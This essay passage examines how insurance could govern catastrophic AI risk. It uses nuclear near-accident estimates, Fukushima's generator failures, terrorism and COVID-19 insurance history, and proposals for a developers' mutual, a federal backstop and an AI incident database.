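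Engineers can learn more about causes, and perhaps about rates, from accidents that almost happened. They estimate the chance that each near-accident would have ended in core damage, add up these chances, and divide by the number of reactor-years. A study that NRC (1982) circulated to its licensing judges used near-accidents to estimate that severe core damage happened 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. The events that contributed most to the estimate were Three Mile Island, a fire among electrical cables at another plant, and the loss of instruments at a third.

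That is close to what the 1981 premiums implied, but it doesn't confirm them, since Three Mile Island influenced both. INPO's team also concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high, according to NRC (1983). The team gave plants credit for repairs made since the accidents, which is reasonable. But it also added the reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the near-accidents in the last few of them, which would make almost any industry look safer.

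An insurer of AI developers would face the same kind of dispute. Suppose that in 100 company-years there are ten incidents in which every safeguard but the last one fails. If the last safeguard fails one time in 1,000, the method predicts one catastrophe in 10,000 company-years. If it fails one time in 30, the estimate rises to one in 300. Insurers can at least pay somebody to test the last safeguard, and developers can learn from each incident which of the other safeguards to repair, whatever the true rate of catastrophes is.

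Testing safeguards separately can also make a system look safer than it is. Raju points out that the Fukushima nuclear complex had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. A developer that uses one AI model to check another could have a similar problem if both models miss the same attack.

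### Terrorism and COVID-19

The history of terrorism insurance suggests that large exposure does not reliably make insurers study rare dangers. Before 2001, standard American business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, so insurers were exposed all over the country. Yet Trout finds that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed their behavior much. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. O'Hare Airport in Chicago ended up paying more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Companies began to sell models of terrorism risk only after the attacks.

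COVID-19 is a better comparison because it hit several kinds of insurer at once. Life insurers came through fairly well. They already had models of pandemics, and some regulators required them to hold money in reserve for one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses. They had not expected long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some lost that argument in court.

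Trout concludes that insurers price rare risks competently once they have recognized them and fail badly when they haven't. That fits the life insurers. But risks are easier to sort into these two groups in hindsight, and a profitable line of insurance may not have had its catastrophe yet. Low policy limits and exclusions, which protect an insurer whether or not it understands the risk, also helped keep nuclear and cyber insurance profitable, as Trout acknowledges.

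Insurers have been warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they may still be prepared for the wrong one. Insurers that covered lost income knew that pandemics happen, but did not foresee that governments would close healthy businesses for months.

### Compulsory cover through a mutual

Trout wants the government to give insurers a large stake in preventing AI catastrophes. Under the proposal, each of the few developers with the most advanced models would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more in insurance against specified disasters. The policies could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not use a captive (an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else), because a captive would do little to challenge its owner's judgment.

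Private insurers probably would not sell that much cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and hardly any to offer much more than $500 million. If we interpret those prices as Chernick and colleagues interpreted nuclear premiums, with 70% left for claims, they would imply that each developer has claims equal to its full policy limit every 14 to 24 years. A few insurers may believe that, but the prices seem more likely to reflect uncertainty about the risk.

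So Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they refused, threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly at a higher price. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members. The government could also require it to search systematically for new kinds of threat, which might help prevent another failure like the one before September 11.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain if the law required more AI insurance. But according to the article, the company did not fund the research. Trout had already argued for compulsory insurance in 2024, as an independent researcher. A mutual owned by developers might also compete with the company.

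The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, points out that reactor designs changed slowly and that investigators could usually trace the harm from an accident back to the reactor. An AI model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several people and many steps. The nuclear industry could also spread the cost of an accident across about 70 reactors in 1981. In a pool of five AI developers, a $2 billion claim against one could cost each of the other four $500 million. That would make them care about one another's safety, but it could also bankrupt a smaller member.

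Developers would also have to show their work to competitors. American nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas and lost little by sharing safety information, but an AI developer's safety methods may reveal how it trains its models. A mutual could limit this exposure by letting its own staff see everything and telling members only what they needed to fix. Knowledge would then spread among members, though not necessarily to the public or to companies that deploy the models.

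Trout responds to Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing that an insurer can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. That is true, but somebody has to find out whether the safeguards work, and a mutual with bad information could impose a useless one on the whole industry.

Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout cites research on American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. A mutual owned by the largest AI companies might lobby more effectively, since its owners would want the same thing. Trout also accepts that private oversight could discourage governments from developing their own expertise, but argues that the two can support each other. The NRC's memo gives some reason to insist on both, because it credits regulators with much of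 the work.

Trout's earlier paper proposes making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a limit, and making them the only companies that victims could sue. The limit would keep premiums affordable, and having one defendant would reduce legal costs. But the mutual would then have little chance of recovering money from anyone else, such as a supplier whose software contributed to the disaster. The plan relies on insurers learning through inspection and research, and would give up most recovery suits to make that easier.

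### A government backstop

Two billion dollars would cover only 2% of the losses in a $100 billion disaster. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, in which the government would pay for catastrophic, correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. CSIS is mainly concerned that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. Another argument for a backstop is that victims might otherwise get almost nothing from a bankrupt developer. Governments also tend to end up paying for disasters anyway, so they may as well set the terms beforehand.

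Trout suggests that a government insuring developers could charge them according to their risk, which would make them pay for some of the danger they create. If it offered cover free or at a flat price, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. The terms can also become outdated, as they did in the nuclear program, where the limit on operators' liability was still $560 million 23 years after Congress set it, though inflation had greatly reduced its value. Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticized the program for having far too little money for a serious accident and for collecting some premiums only after one had happened, which they thought gave an illusion of coverage. They proposed that utilities set up their own compensation fund if insurers would not provide enough cover.

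A backstop also limits what an insurer can gain from research. If a mutual pays the first $2 billion and the government pays the rest, the mutual has no financial reason to find out what would turn a $2 billion accident into a $100 billion one. The government does, and it can publish its findings without helping a competitor.

CSIS would start with a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one for aviation safety reports. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. Congress could require developers to report near-accidents to the database before they qualify for the backstop, so reports would begin to arrive before the first catastrophe.
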